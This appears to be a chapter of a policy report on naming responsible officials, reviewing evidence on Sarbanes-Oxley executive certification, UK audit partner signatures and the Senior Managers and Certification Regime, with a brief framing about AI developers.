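Authority and inspection might account for any improvement in safety compliance that seems to come from naming an official. An organization with frequent inspections, good records and a well-funded safety team might improve just as much without naming anyone. Naming an official is worthwhile only if it improves compliance beyond what these other measures achieve.

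Finally, evidence from banks or laboratories might not carry over to AI. An AI developer has its own usage records, so it may rely less on an official's word than a financial regulator does. But the developer can't see what a customer's staff do with the model's answers, and it may not ask for fear of losing a paying customer.

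## Did personal certification change financial reports?

The largest trial of personal certification followed the bankruptcy of Enron, an American energy company, in December 2001. Its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told a congressional committee that he had not known of any accounting practices designed to hide debt. *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley* (Engebretson and Meier, 2011) explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directly addressed this defense. The certifications it required began in August 2002, under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Researchers still disagree about whether the certifications made companies' reports more honest.

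### What the executives sign

Sarbanes-Oxley contains two certifications, and the chief executive and the chief financial officer must make both. Section 302, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers what the officers know and what they have done. Each states that he or she has reviewed the report, that to his or her knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the figures fairly present the company's condition. ("Material" means important enough to matter to an investor.)

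The officers also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, say that they have evaluated those controls within the past 90 days, and report their conclusions. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

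The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" qualifies only the statements about accuracy, so it offers limited help to a defense like Skilling's. The officers must also state, without that qualification, that they have designed controls to ensure that material information reaches them. If a chief executive never heard about a billion dollars of hidden debt, his ignorance is a reason to doubt his statement about the controls.

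Section 906 added a criminal offense to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section requires a separate written statement that the report complies fully with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who makes this statement knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

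Personal certification was only partly new. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, points out that top officers were already responsible as signatories for what their companies disclosed. A federal appeals court had also held in 2000 that an officer who signs a filing "makes" the statements in it. Certification added fixed wording, statements about controls and criminal liability attached to the signature. Any large effect of certification would therefore have to come from these additions.

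### The work behind a signature

The SEC did not let officers change the wording of the section 302 certification or have someone else sign it under a power of attorney. It required no particular procedure for preparing to sign, but recommended that each company set up a disclosure committee to decide what information was material and had to go into the report. Members could include the controller (who runs the accounting department), the general counsel, the chief risk officer, the head of investor relations and people from the business units.

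Many companies also use sub-certifications. At a hypothetical manufacturer with plants in 12 countries, the finance manager of each plant signs a statement two weeks before the quarterly report is due. The manager in Brazil confirms that her sales figures are complete and that she knows of no unrecorded debts, but lists a $3 million invoice that a customer refuses to pay. The disclosure committee asks for the correspondence with the customer and decides whether investors need to know about the dispute.

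Meanwhile, internal auditors test a sample of controls. They might check whether any employee can both add a new supplier and approve payments to it, since that employee could easily pay a fake company. The committee then takes the draft report, the list of exceptions and the test results to the chief executive and chief financial officer, who ask questions and sign the certification.

Sub-certification helps because it puts the question to people who know the answer. A chief executive in Ohio can't tell whether a Brazilian customer will pay, but the local finance manager might. Because sub-certifications carry information upward, though, they are better at catching a plant manager's mistake than a fraud directed by the chief executive, who can collect 60 honest statements from his subordinates and then falsify the accounts at headquarters.

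The SEC's rule also required companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures" for everything they must report, including matters outside the accounts. The SEC can act against a company that neglects these controls even if its reports are accurate, so it doesn't have to wait for investors to lose money. The duty therefore applies partly to how companies prepare their reports, in line with the research on process accountability.

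Engebretson and Meier surveyed accounting educators, public accountants, internal auditors, financial analysts and bankers, who disagreed about how well certification would work. The educators were much more positive than the others. Bankers were the most negative on most questions and had little confidence that certification would improve corporate reporting. These are only opinions, but the bankers' views deserve more weight than most because bankers use company reports to decide whom to lend to.

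### What investors learned from the first signatures

The SEC began to require sworn statements from executives before Congress passed the Act. Its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, dated June 27, 2002, covered companies with revenues above $1.2 billion. The list that the SEC (2002) posted in July named 947 companies. The top two officers of each had to swear that its recent reports were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC estimated that this would take about 25 hours on average.

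The order looked like a good natural experiment because executives could choose between two sworn statements, the SEC published their answers, and most faced the same August 14 deadline. If investors had doubted the accounts, share prices should have risen at companies whose officers certified the accounts and fallen at those whose officers did not.

Officers at nearly every company signed the certification. Of 691 companies with a mid-August deadline, the SEC cited 16 for failing to vouch adequately for their accounts, according to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002). Many of the 16, including Enron and WorldCom, had accounting problems that were already widely known. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, followed 833 companies through the end of 2002. Officers at 816 companies signed exactly what the SEC had asked for, those at 12 used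 the wrong format, and those at only five explained why they could not certify.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 of the companies. They found that certification was a "non-event" for the companies that certified, as was the missed deadline for those that did not. They concluded that a chief executive's certification of earnings has no value to investors.

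The effect might have been too small to find easily. If investors saw a 0.5% chance that a company would fail to certify, and expected failure to cut its share price by 20%, the price would already include a discount of 0.1% (0.5% × 20%). Certification would then raise the price by only about 0.1%. Many shares move by 1% or 2% on an ordinary day, which could hide such a small gain even in an average over hundreds of companies.

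Griffin (2003) and his co-author David Lont reached a different conclusion in *Taking the Oath*, which covered 645 of the companies. They looked at how far each share price moved relative to the market, ignoring whether it went up or down:

response = |company's return − market return| ÷ usual variation in that gap

The study compared the results with how the market responded to the same companies' filings from 1995 to 2001. Prices moved by unusually large amounts around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC's proposal to extend certification to all companies, and the August 14 deadline.

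Both studies can be right because they mostly measured different things. The table shows abnormal returns for four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Ordinary day | Certification day |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1% | +3% |
| B | −1% | −3% |
| C | +1% | +2% |
| D | −1% | −2% |
| Average | 0% | 0% |
| Average size, ignoring direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The average return on certification day was not unusual, but the typical stock price moved two and a half times as far as usual. This could happen if investors thought the new duty would help some companies and burden others. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2003) confirms that Griffin and Lont also found no abnormal returns on average in a later version of their paper.

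This evidence is not conclusive, because Bhattacharya and colleagues also looked for a rise in volatility and found none. Griffin and Lont attribute that result to the method. Bhattacharya's team estimated normal price movements from a period that included the days around certification, which makes an unusual movement on those days harder to detect. They also did not adjust for companies that had announced their earnings at about the same time.

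But Griffin and Lont's method also has a problem, because they subtracted the market's return one-for-one, as though every share normally moved with the market. A share that usually moves 1.5 times as far as the market would rise 6% on a day when the market rose 4%, and they would count the extra 2 points as news about the company. Share prices were swinging widely that summer, so some of the response may have nothing to do with certification. When they compared each company with its own industry instead, the result for August 14 weakened and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If anything, certifications filed on other days produced a smaller response than average.

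A bigger price movement may also be a bad sign. In a letter to the SEC about the study, Griffin attributed it to investors' uncertainty, and perhaps confusion, about what certification and the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley would cost. He warned that raising money would become more expensive for American companies if the uncertainty persisted.

Other researchers found that signatures reassured investors, especially about companies they had reason to doubt. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares in companies that certified by the deadline returned more than expected, on average. The effect was larger for companies that were under investigation, recognized revenue aggressively or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The gap between the shares' buying and selling prices also narrowed. That gap tends to widen when traders fear that others know more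 than they do.

Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. She estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1%. The rise was statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days before the deadline, perhaps because the first signatures reassured investors about the other banks. By the arithmetic above, a 1% gain would make sense if investors had thought a bank had a 5% chance of failing to certify. The gains were larger at banks that were harder to assess, and analysts' forecasts for the certifying banks differed less the following year.

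Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found higher returns at companies where the chief executive who signed owned more of the company's shares or sat on more outside boards. Investors may reasonably trust a certification more when the signer has more to lose if it is false.

None of this shows that certification changed what companies did. The SEC's order covered their annual reports for 2001 and their quarterly reports for 2002, and most of these were already public. An executive could check them again and correct any errors, but Griffin and Lont note that the first certifications did not produce a wave of restatements. The rise in bank shares suggests that investors were relieved to learn the accounts were sound. Researchers had to look at reports that companies prepared after the duty began to find out whether it made accounts sounder.

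### Did the accounts become more honest?

Researchers can't see most accounting fraud, so they look for signs that managers have adjusted profits to suit themselves. They usually examine accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded without a matching movement of cash so far. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer has until February to pay, the sale counts toward December's profit. The company must estimate how much of the $10 million it will never collect. By lowering that estimate from 5% to 2%, it can raise its profit by $300,000 without selling anything else.

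Some accruals are normal, and growing companies tend to have more of them. Researchers therefore estimate what a company's accruals should be from its size, its sales growth, its past profitability and the pattern in its industry. Discretionary accruals are what remains:

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − expected accruals

A company with $500 million of assets might report accruals of $25 million when the model predicts $15 million. The $10 million difference, or 2% of assets, is its discretionary accruals. Managers may have inflated the profit, or the model may not suit the company. For example, a firm that has just won a large contract may have high discretionary accruals even if its managers have not inflated its profit.

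The best-known study of what happened next is Cohen, Dey and Lys's *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (2004). It found that companies increasingly used accruals to manage their earnings from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, and did so significantly less afterwards. But real earnings management, which means changing business decisions to hit a profit target, had been falling before the Act and rose significantly after it.

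If Cohen and colleagues are right, certification made financial reports more accurate but encouraged some managers to run their companies worse. Suppose a chief executive is $2 million short of his target. He can lower the company's estimate of bad debts, which might make his certificate false, or he can postpone $2 million of maintenance until January. A machine might then break down, but the report will correctly show the lower maintenance spending, so he can sign it honestly. Any duty to certify one kind of conduct could similarly push people toward conduct that the certificate doesn't cover.

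But the timing does not prove that certification was responsible. Cohen and colleagues found that accrual management had risen at the same time as executives' pay in shares and options, and that it was greater where executives held more unexercised options. Option holders gain when the share price rises, which gives them a reason to make profits look good. Share prices had been falling since 2000, and many options had lost their value, so managers may have had less to gain from inflating profits, regardless of certification.

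*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports a different pattern. In that study, both accrual and real earnings management fell soon after the new rules. Real earnings management stayed lower in the long run, but accrual management returned to its old level. This is nearly the opposite of a lasting shift from accounting tricks to business decisions. The return of accrual management would fit the concern that signing becomes routine, but fading memories of Enron could also explain it.

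Wilson, in *Financial Reporting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, found no improvement. He looked for a downward trend in discretionary accruals, using 25,854 annual observations from more than 4,000 companies between 2000 and 2005. But his averages are hard to trust. They went from −9% of assets in 2004 to −55% in 2005, probably because a few extreme cases dominated the results. A straight-line trend over six years is also a poor way to detect a change that began in mid-2002.

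Mastrolia (2009) came closer to testing certification itself in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?* by looking at quarterly reports, which officers must certify but auditors examine less thoroughly than annual ones. Reporting improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively before Sarbanes-Oxley and got worse at those that had managed them very little. She suggests that certification may be most effective at restraining the worst offenders.

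Chance could also explain Mastrolia's results. Suppose two companies' discretionary accruals both average 3% of assets over many years. By chance, one has 5% in the years before the Act and the other has 1%, so a researcher labels the first "aggressive" and the second "low". Afterward, both return to 3%. The aggressive company appears to have improved by 2 percentage points and the other to have worsened by 2, though neither has changed its behavior. Mastrolia's results follow this pattern. They could still reflect a real effect, but a convincing test would have to show that the aggressive companies improved by more than chance would predict.

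India provides a better comparison because its Companies Act of 2013 made top executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, examined 4,128 listed companies for two years before the Act and two years after. They looked for signs that managers were rounding profits up slightly, which is a common trick. A manager whose company has earned 49.8 million rupees, for example, may be tempted to report 50 million because it sounds much better. If many managers do this, unusually many profit figures will have zero as their second digit, and unusually few will have nine.

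The researchers used Benford's law to judge how many is too many. The law describes how often each digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. Zero should be the second digit about 12% of the time and nine about 8.5% of the time. Annual profits differed significantly from this pattern before the Act but not afterward. Quarterly profits, which nobody had to certify, showed no improvement.

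This design helps because the certified and uncertified figures come from the same companies in the same years, so a scandal or a recession should affect both. But auditors also check annual accounts more closely, so any tightening of audits after 2013 would produce the same difference. And a deviation can be statistically significant before the Act and not afterward without having shrunk much. Still, of the studies that compare reports before and after a mandate, this one gives the best reason to think that a signature changed the figures, even if the trick was minor.

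### The audit of controls

American studies are also hard to interpret because Sarbanes-Oxley changed the audit too. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls each year, and requires the outside auditor to test the controls and report on them. This is much more intrusive than a signature. If a company's accounts improved in 2005, it may be because an auditor had spent weeks checking who could approve payments, rather than because the chief executive was more careful about what he signed.

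Even with this check, companies often failed to report weak controls. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later restated their accounts because of errors traced to weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses while publishing the wrong figures, and that share declined over time. Executives at the others had signed certificates about controls that did not work.

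Some of these executives may have been lying, but a weakness is much easier to recognize once it has caused an error. Rice and Weber's sample also leaves out companies that found and fixed a weakness before it did any damage, which is what certification is supposed to achieve. The finding can't show how often certification works, but it does show that a certificate of good controls, even one backed by an auditor's report, is not strong evidence that the controls are good.

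Section 404 took effect at different times for different companies, which helps researchers separate its effects from those of certification. Larger companies first had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2004, more than two years after certification began. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. In 2010 these smaller companies became permanently exempt from the audit, though by then their managers had to assess the controls. They had to certify their reports throughout this period.

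| Period | Larger companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2002 | Neither duty | Neither duty |
| August 2002 to November 2004 | Certification | Certification |
| After November 2004 | Certification and audit of controls | Certification without the audit |

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the section's $75 million threshold and found that those subject to its audit requirement reported more conservative earnings. Executives on both sides had to certify their reports, so certification can't explain the difference. Studies that compare all companies before and after 2002 and attribute the whole change to certification therefore probably overstate its effect.

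The middle row is more useful for judging certification, but it has no comparison group, because the signature was required at every company that filed regular reports with the SEC. Researchers can use the exemption to subtract the effect of the audit, but not to separate the effect of the signature from that of other changes introduced in the summer of 2002. One such change required chief executives and chief financial officers to repay bonuses if misconduct at their company led to a restatement.

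The exemption also gives some evidence about who took the blame. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) examined whether 410 companies that restated their accounts between 1997 and 2006 replaced their chief executives within a year. After Sarbanes-Oxley, exempt companies became 45% more likely to do so, while companies subject to section 404 became 26% less likely. There was no such difference for chief financial officers, who have more direct control over the accounts.

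Pozner and colleagues argue that having to meet a strict law makes a company look respectable, so its board feels less pressure to dismiss someone after a failure. An exempt company has to prove that it is serious, and replacing the chief executive is a visible way to do so. Edelman found a similar pattern in employment cases, where judges took having a procedure as a sign of good conduct. If they are right, a demanding compliance regime could protect the person it was supposed to hold responsible.

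It would be natural to expect the opposite, and there are other explanations.

The exempt and covered companies may have restated for different reasons. Auditors who test controls find many small errors, and a board has little reason to dismiss a chief executive over a small error. Many of the restatements also came before November 2004, when neither group had yet gone through the new audit.

### When auditors had to sign

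The effect of naming is easier to isolate with auditors, because regulators made the person in charge of an audit identifiable without also adding a requirement as large as section 404. A partner in the accounting firm leads each audit and decides, on the firm's behalf, whether to approve the accounts. Traditionally, audit reports in Britain and the United States carried only the firm's name, so investors could not tell which partner was responsible.

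For financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008, Britain has required the audit partner to sign the report in his or her own name, on behalf of the firm. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audits improved. Companies' discretionary accruals shrank, and fewer companies reported earnings that just met a target. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees rose, which suggests that partners did more work or wanted more pay for the added risk.

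The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which gave auditors many other reasons to be cautious in 2009. A comparison with companies abroad can only partly separate the rule's effect from the crisis's, because the crisis hit some countries harder than others.

The United States adopted a weaker rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors, considered requiring the audit partner's signature but dropped the idea after accounting firms objected that it might expose partners to lawsuits. Since January 31, 2017, firms have instead had to name the partner on a separate form, which the board publishes in a searchable database. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used difference-in-differences with several comparison groups and found no clear effect on audit quality.

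The British rule requires the partner to sign before the report goes out, and the partner could refuse. Under the American rule, the firm fills in the form, normally within 35 days after the company files the audit report, when the partner can no longer change the report. Moriarty's bystanders intervened more often after they had agreed to watch someone's belongings, and signing is closer to that agreement than being listed in a database.

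But the two countries also had different starting points. By 2017 the American board had been inspecting audits for more than a decade, so American audits may have had less room to improve. The inspectors and the client already knew who the partner was, so the form gave new information only to investors and the public. A fair test would need one country to require signatures from some partners and only the names of others, which neither did.

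If signing did improve British audits, fear of being sued is probably not the main reason, because the Companies Act 2006 states that being identified as the signing partner creates no additional civil liability. Partners could still have worried about their reputations, or about a regulator who now had their signature. They may also have read the report more carefully because their own name was on it.

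## Does it matter whether the named person is punished?

British audit partners seem to have become more careful once they had to sign their reports, although the law shielded them from extra lawsuits. If so, naming the responsible person can help even when it brings no new punishment. Two larger systems do provide for punishment, but regulators in both countries have rarely imposed it on individuals. American executives who certify false accounts can face long prison terms, and British regulators can fine senior bankers who neglect their duties.

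### Certificates the SEC left alone

Prosecutors can charge false certification as a crime, while the SEC enforces the section 302 certificate through civil cases. In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the SEC can sue officers who certify false statements as well as those who file no certificate.

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, found that the SEC made very little use of this power over more than two decades. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they write that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen cases against chief executives or chief financial officers under the certification rule from 2020 to 2024. It filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. The officers it accused mostly worked at small companies, and cases against officers at S&P 500 companies were "nearly nonexistent."

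The SEC also tends to add a false certification claim to a fraud case it is bringing anyway. It has apparently brought only one case solely over a knowingly false certificate. It has never brought one solely over a careless certificate, although Steinberg and Steinberg read the rule as covering negligence. Some officers have settled claims that they were merely negligent, but an officer who refuses to settle can expect the SEC to accuse him of fraud in court.

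Steinberg and Steinberg therefore conclude that the law has missed its aim. Congress wanted certification to deter fraud and to make executives check their companies' reports. Fraud was already illegal, so the new power was most useful against executives who signed without checking. The SEC has hardly ever pursued them for that alone, though it could have. *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, by the lawyer Posner, describes an early complaint alleging that a chief executive signed a filing and its certificate without reading either. The complaint also alleged forged auditors' reports, but Posner pointed out that the SEC could bring the same charge in much milder cases.

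Penalties for individuals can be small. According to Posner, the biotechnology company Kiromic reported its own disclosure failures to the SEC and paid no fine. Its former chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and its former finance chief $20,000.

Whether fewer than five cases a year deter a dishonest executive depends on the share of false certificates that lead to a case, and nobody knows how many certificates are false. The table assumes 4,000 listed companies and five cases a year, each against officers of a different company.

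| Share of companies with a false certificate | Number of companies | Chance of a certification case that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 25% |
| 2% | 80 | 6% |
| 10% | 400 | 1% |

An executive who lies also risks an ordinary fraud case, so his total risk is higher than the last column shows. The risk is lower for an executive who is only careless, because the SEC brings these cases mostly against people it also suspects of fraud.

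Most of the companies Rice and Weber studied had vouched for controls that later proved weak, so the SEC probably could have penalized many careless signers. That makes it hard to believe the penalty went unused because executives became so careful that hardly anyone broke the rule.

Enforcement has since become rarer still. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts only 10 new accounting and auditing cases of any kind in 2025, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. The law firm Jones Day expects the SEC to fine companies less and concentrate on individuals, which could partly make up for the decline. If the threat of punishment has been keeping accounts accurate, they should now become less accurate, though the errors may take years to surface.

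### The trial of Richard Scrushy

Prosecutors failed in an early attempt to enforce the criminal penalty. HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, and its founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, accused him of conspiracy, several kinds of fraud, money laundering and false certification. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and five former chief financial officers testified against him. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005 after 21 days of deliberation, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

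To convict Scrushy of false certification, prosecutors had to prove that he signed a false report and knew it was false. The defense did not deny the fraud but blamed his aides, including all five finance chiefs, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005). The charge therefore depended on what Scrushy knew, and the main witnesses to that had taken part in the fraud. In a statement that the judge read out, the jurors said that the government lacked substantial evidence and that its witnesses lacked credibility (American Medical News, 2005).

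Other prosecutions could have the same problem. The people who can best testify that a chief executive knew about a fraud are usually the ones who carried it out, and they may hope for shorter sentences for testifying. If they also signed sub-certifications, the chief executive can use their signatures as evidence that they deceived him.

The verdict is weaker evidence about the certification law. The charge was one of 36 and was not central to the government's case, analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005). Jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, one lawyer pointed out that a conviction for false certification would have followed almost automatically if jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud. But the signature therefore did little to help prosecutors, who still had to prove what he knew.

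A lower standard of fault would make cases easier to win. Suppose an internal auditor emails a chief executive to warn that $200 million of the company's assets may not exist.

| What the chief executive does | Type of fault |
|---|---|
| Confirms that the assets don't exist, then signs | Knowledge |
| Sees that the warning may well be right, then signs without checking | Recklessness |
| Signs without opening the email or asking what the auditors found | Negligence |

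The Sarbanes-Oxley criminal penalty applies only to executives who certify a report they know is false. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argues that Congress should extend it to recklessness, partly because this would make companies' reports more accurate. It is easier to prove that an executive ignored a warning than that he believed it, since the email containing the warning shows that he received it. But prison is a harsh punishment for bad judgment, and executives who fear it may spend more time creating evidence that they were careful than reading the accounts.

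The rule requiring top officers to repay bonuses when misconduct leads to a restatement avoids this problem. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit held that it applies even to officers who did nothing wrong. An executive in Scrushy's position could not keep the money by blaming his aides, so he would have a reason to find out what they were doing.

### Britain names people in advance

Britain relied more on a continuing duty than on a signature. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since the end of 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. It grew out of the parliamentary commission's complaint that bankers had used collective decisions to avoid personal responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, enforces the regime alongside the Financial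 Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business he or she answers for. The firm also draws up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Some duties, such as overseeing outsourced work and protecting whistleblowers, must go to a senior manager.

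A senior manager must take reasonable steps to make sure their area follows the rules. This is closer to process accountability than outcome accountability, because a manager whose staff break a rule is not automatically at fault. The PRA may consider the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager delegated work sensibly and supervised it.

Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders who take large risks, could still do serious harm. Once a year, the firm must check that each of these employees is honest, competent and financially sound enough for the job, and then issue a certificate. This is different from "certification" in American accounting. A firm that hires a senior manager or certified employee must also get references from that person's employers of the past six years.

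### What banks told their own regulator

For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers and asked whether the regime had meaningfully changed behavior across the industry. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said it had changed behavior for the better.

The PRA received answers to this question from 119 of the 140 firms in its sample, and about 114 were positive. Even if the other 21 firms all saw no benefit, about 81% of the sample would still have seen one, so missing answers are not the main problem.

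The survey's weakness is that firms were answering a regulator that supervises them and approves their senior managers. Few would want to report that the rules had made no difference, and a senior manager responsible for putting the regime into practice would have been judging their own work. The PRA acknowledged that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates should be interpreted with caution.

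Firms' examples of improvements are more informative because they are specific. Some reported better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities for the board. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors increasingly wrote to firms after important meetings to ask which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. These benefits are plausible and don't require anyone to be fined.

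A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their bosses to flatter the regulator, so this is better evidence than the PRA's survey. However, the mix of employees changed over those years, and the survey made no comparison with an industry outside the regime.

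Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, though it supervised some 7,850 senior management posts. This could mean senior managers behaved well, or that firms were reluctant to discipline them. Firms did cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

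### Few fines, and perhaps less need for them

Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, thought that the regime could improve bank culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back. In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) found only one penalty under the regime. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received it for trying to identify a whistleblower, and it came to a fraction of his yearly pay. She worried that bankers who stood to earn large bonuses would not fear the regulators, but she also said penalties might be rare because the regime was preventing misconduct.

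For *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had put the regime into practice or were subject to it. Participants appeared to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about whether culture had. The lack of enforcement seemed to matter little, except as a signal.

*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports that interviewees were split over whether the small number of enforcement cases meant that the regulators had failed. The interviewees had a personal interest in the answer, since they could be fined themselves. Still, they were well placed to describe how the regime had affected their own work, and many described changes even though there had been few fines.

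One reason may be that the regime works partly by screening people before they start. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior roles. It had never formally rejected an application, but firms withdrew 98 that year. Firms may have withdrawn some because the candidate changed jobs or lost interest, and others because the PRA had doubts about the candidate, which would keep unsuitable people out of senior jobs without punishing anyone.

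The interviews also partly support the skeptics. Some participants said that managers had become defensive, consulted lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Firms had worked very hard on the regime when it began in 2016, but regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. The interviews did not support reports that candidates wanted "danger money" to take senior jobs, which is reassuring about recruitment at banks but less so about recruitment at small laboratories.

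Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. An investigation can worry a manager for years even if it ends without a fine, so counting only fines understates the threat.

### TSB's failed migration

The case against Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" can require. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB had been using computer systems owned by Lloyds, its former parent. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, and TSB later decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

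There was very little doubt that Abarca was responsible for the migration. From March 2016, his statement of responsibilities covered TSB's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and had previously been chief executive of SABIS in Spain. A separate register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable.

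SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contract for this work. In an October 2017 report to TSB's board, the chief risk officer raised a concern that the bank still could not understand the risks in what SABIS would provide. Some services that TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, were already having problems. TSB postponed the main migration from November 2017 to 2018, and Abarca played a key part in that decision. But he did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

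On April 5, 2018, SABIS sent him a letter saying that it expected to be ready. Some tests were unfinished. Three of SABIS's four most critical suppliers had told it they were ready, and it was waiting to hear from the fourth. TSB did not receive copies of the suppliers' statements at the time, and most of the statements included caveats about unfinished work.

Twelve days later, Abarca signed an attestation for the board. The heads of the other business functions signed attestations with the same wording, but his had an extra paragraph about SABIS. It ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board had a 972-page memorandum to read before it decided whether to proceed, but its papers did not include SABIS's letter.

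TSB switched systems that weekend. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems reached all 550 branches. Going back to the Lloyds systems was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took at least eight months to resolve it.

The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, five years after the migration. It started with his income for the last tax year before the breach ended, took 15% of it to reflect the seriousness of the breach, and then gave him a 30% discount for settling:

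£777,357 × 15% × 70% ≈ £81,620

The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, which partly described what SABIS hoped would be ready rather than what was ready. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He could have asked for an updated letter once the last tests were finished, and checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

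Skeptics could reasonably cite this case, because the migration failed even though Abarca had a written duty and faced a personal penalty for more than two years. SABIS's letter worked much like a sub-certification, and he passed its assurance upward without testing it. The executives' attestations were identical, as one would expect if signing had become routine. Abarca's former job at SABIS may have made it harder for him to question the company, though the PRA did not list this among his failings.

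The fine was about a tenth of one year's income, so by the earlier break-even arithmetic it would not deter someone who expected to gain much from cutting corners. But the PRA also published a detailed account of his mistakes under his name, which may have harmed him more than the fine did. Other banks' technology chiefs could read it and learn that a supplier's letter was not enough. This may be what Hickman and Brener's interviewees meant by a signal. One well-explained case can make the vague phrase "reasonable steps" clearer to thousands of managers who will never be investigated.

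### The reforms of 2026

Ten years after the regime began, the government and regulators set out to halve its administrative burden while keeping senior managers personally accountable. Most of the first changes took effect on April 24, 2026. Chambers' *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms* (2026) explains that firms now have up to six months to tell regulators about changes to statements of responsibilities. A firm replacing a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, whereas before it had to receive approval within that time. The candidate can do the job while waiting for a decision.

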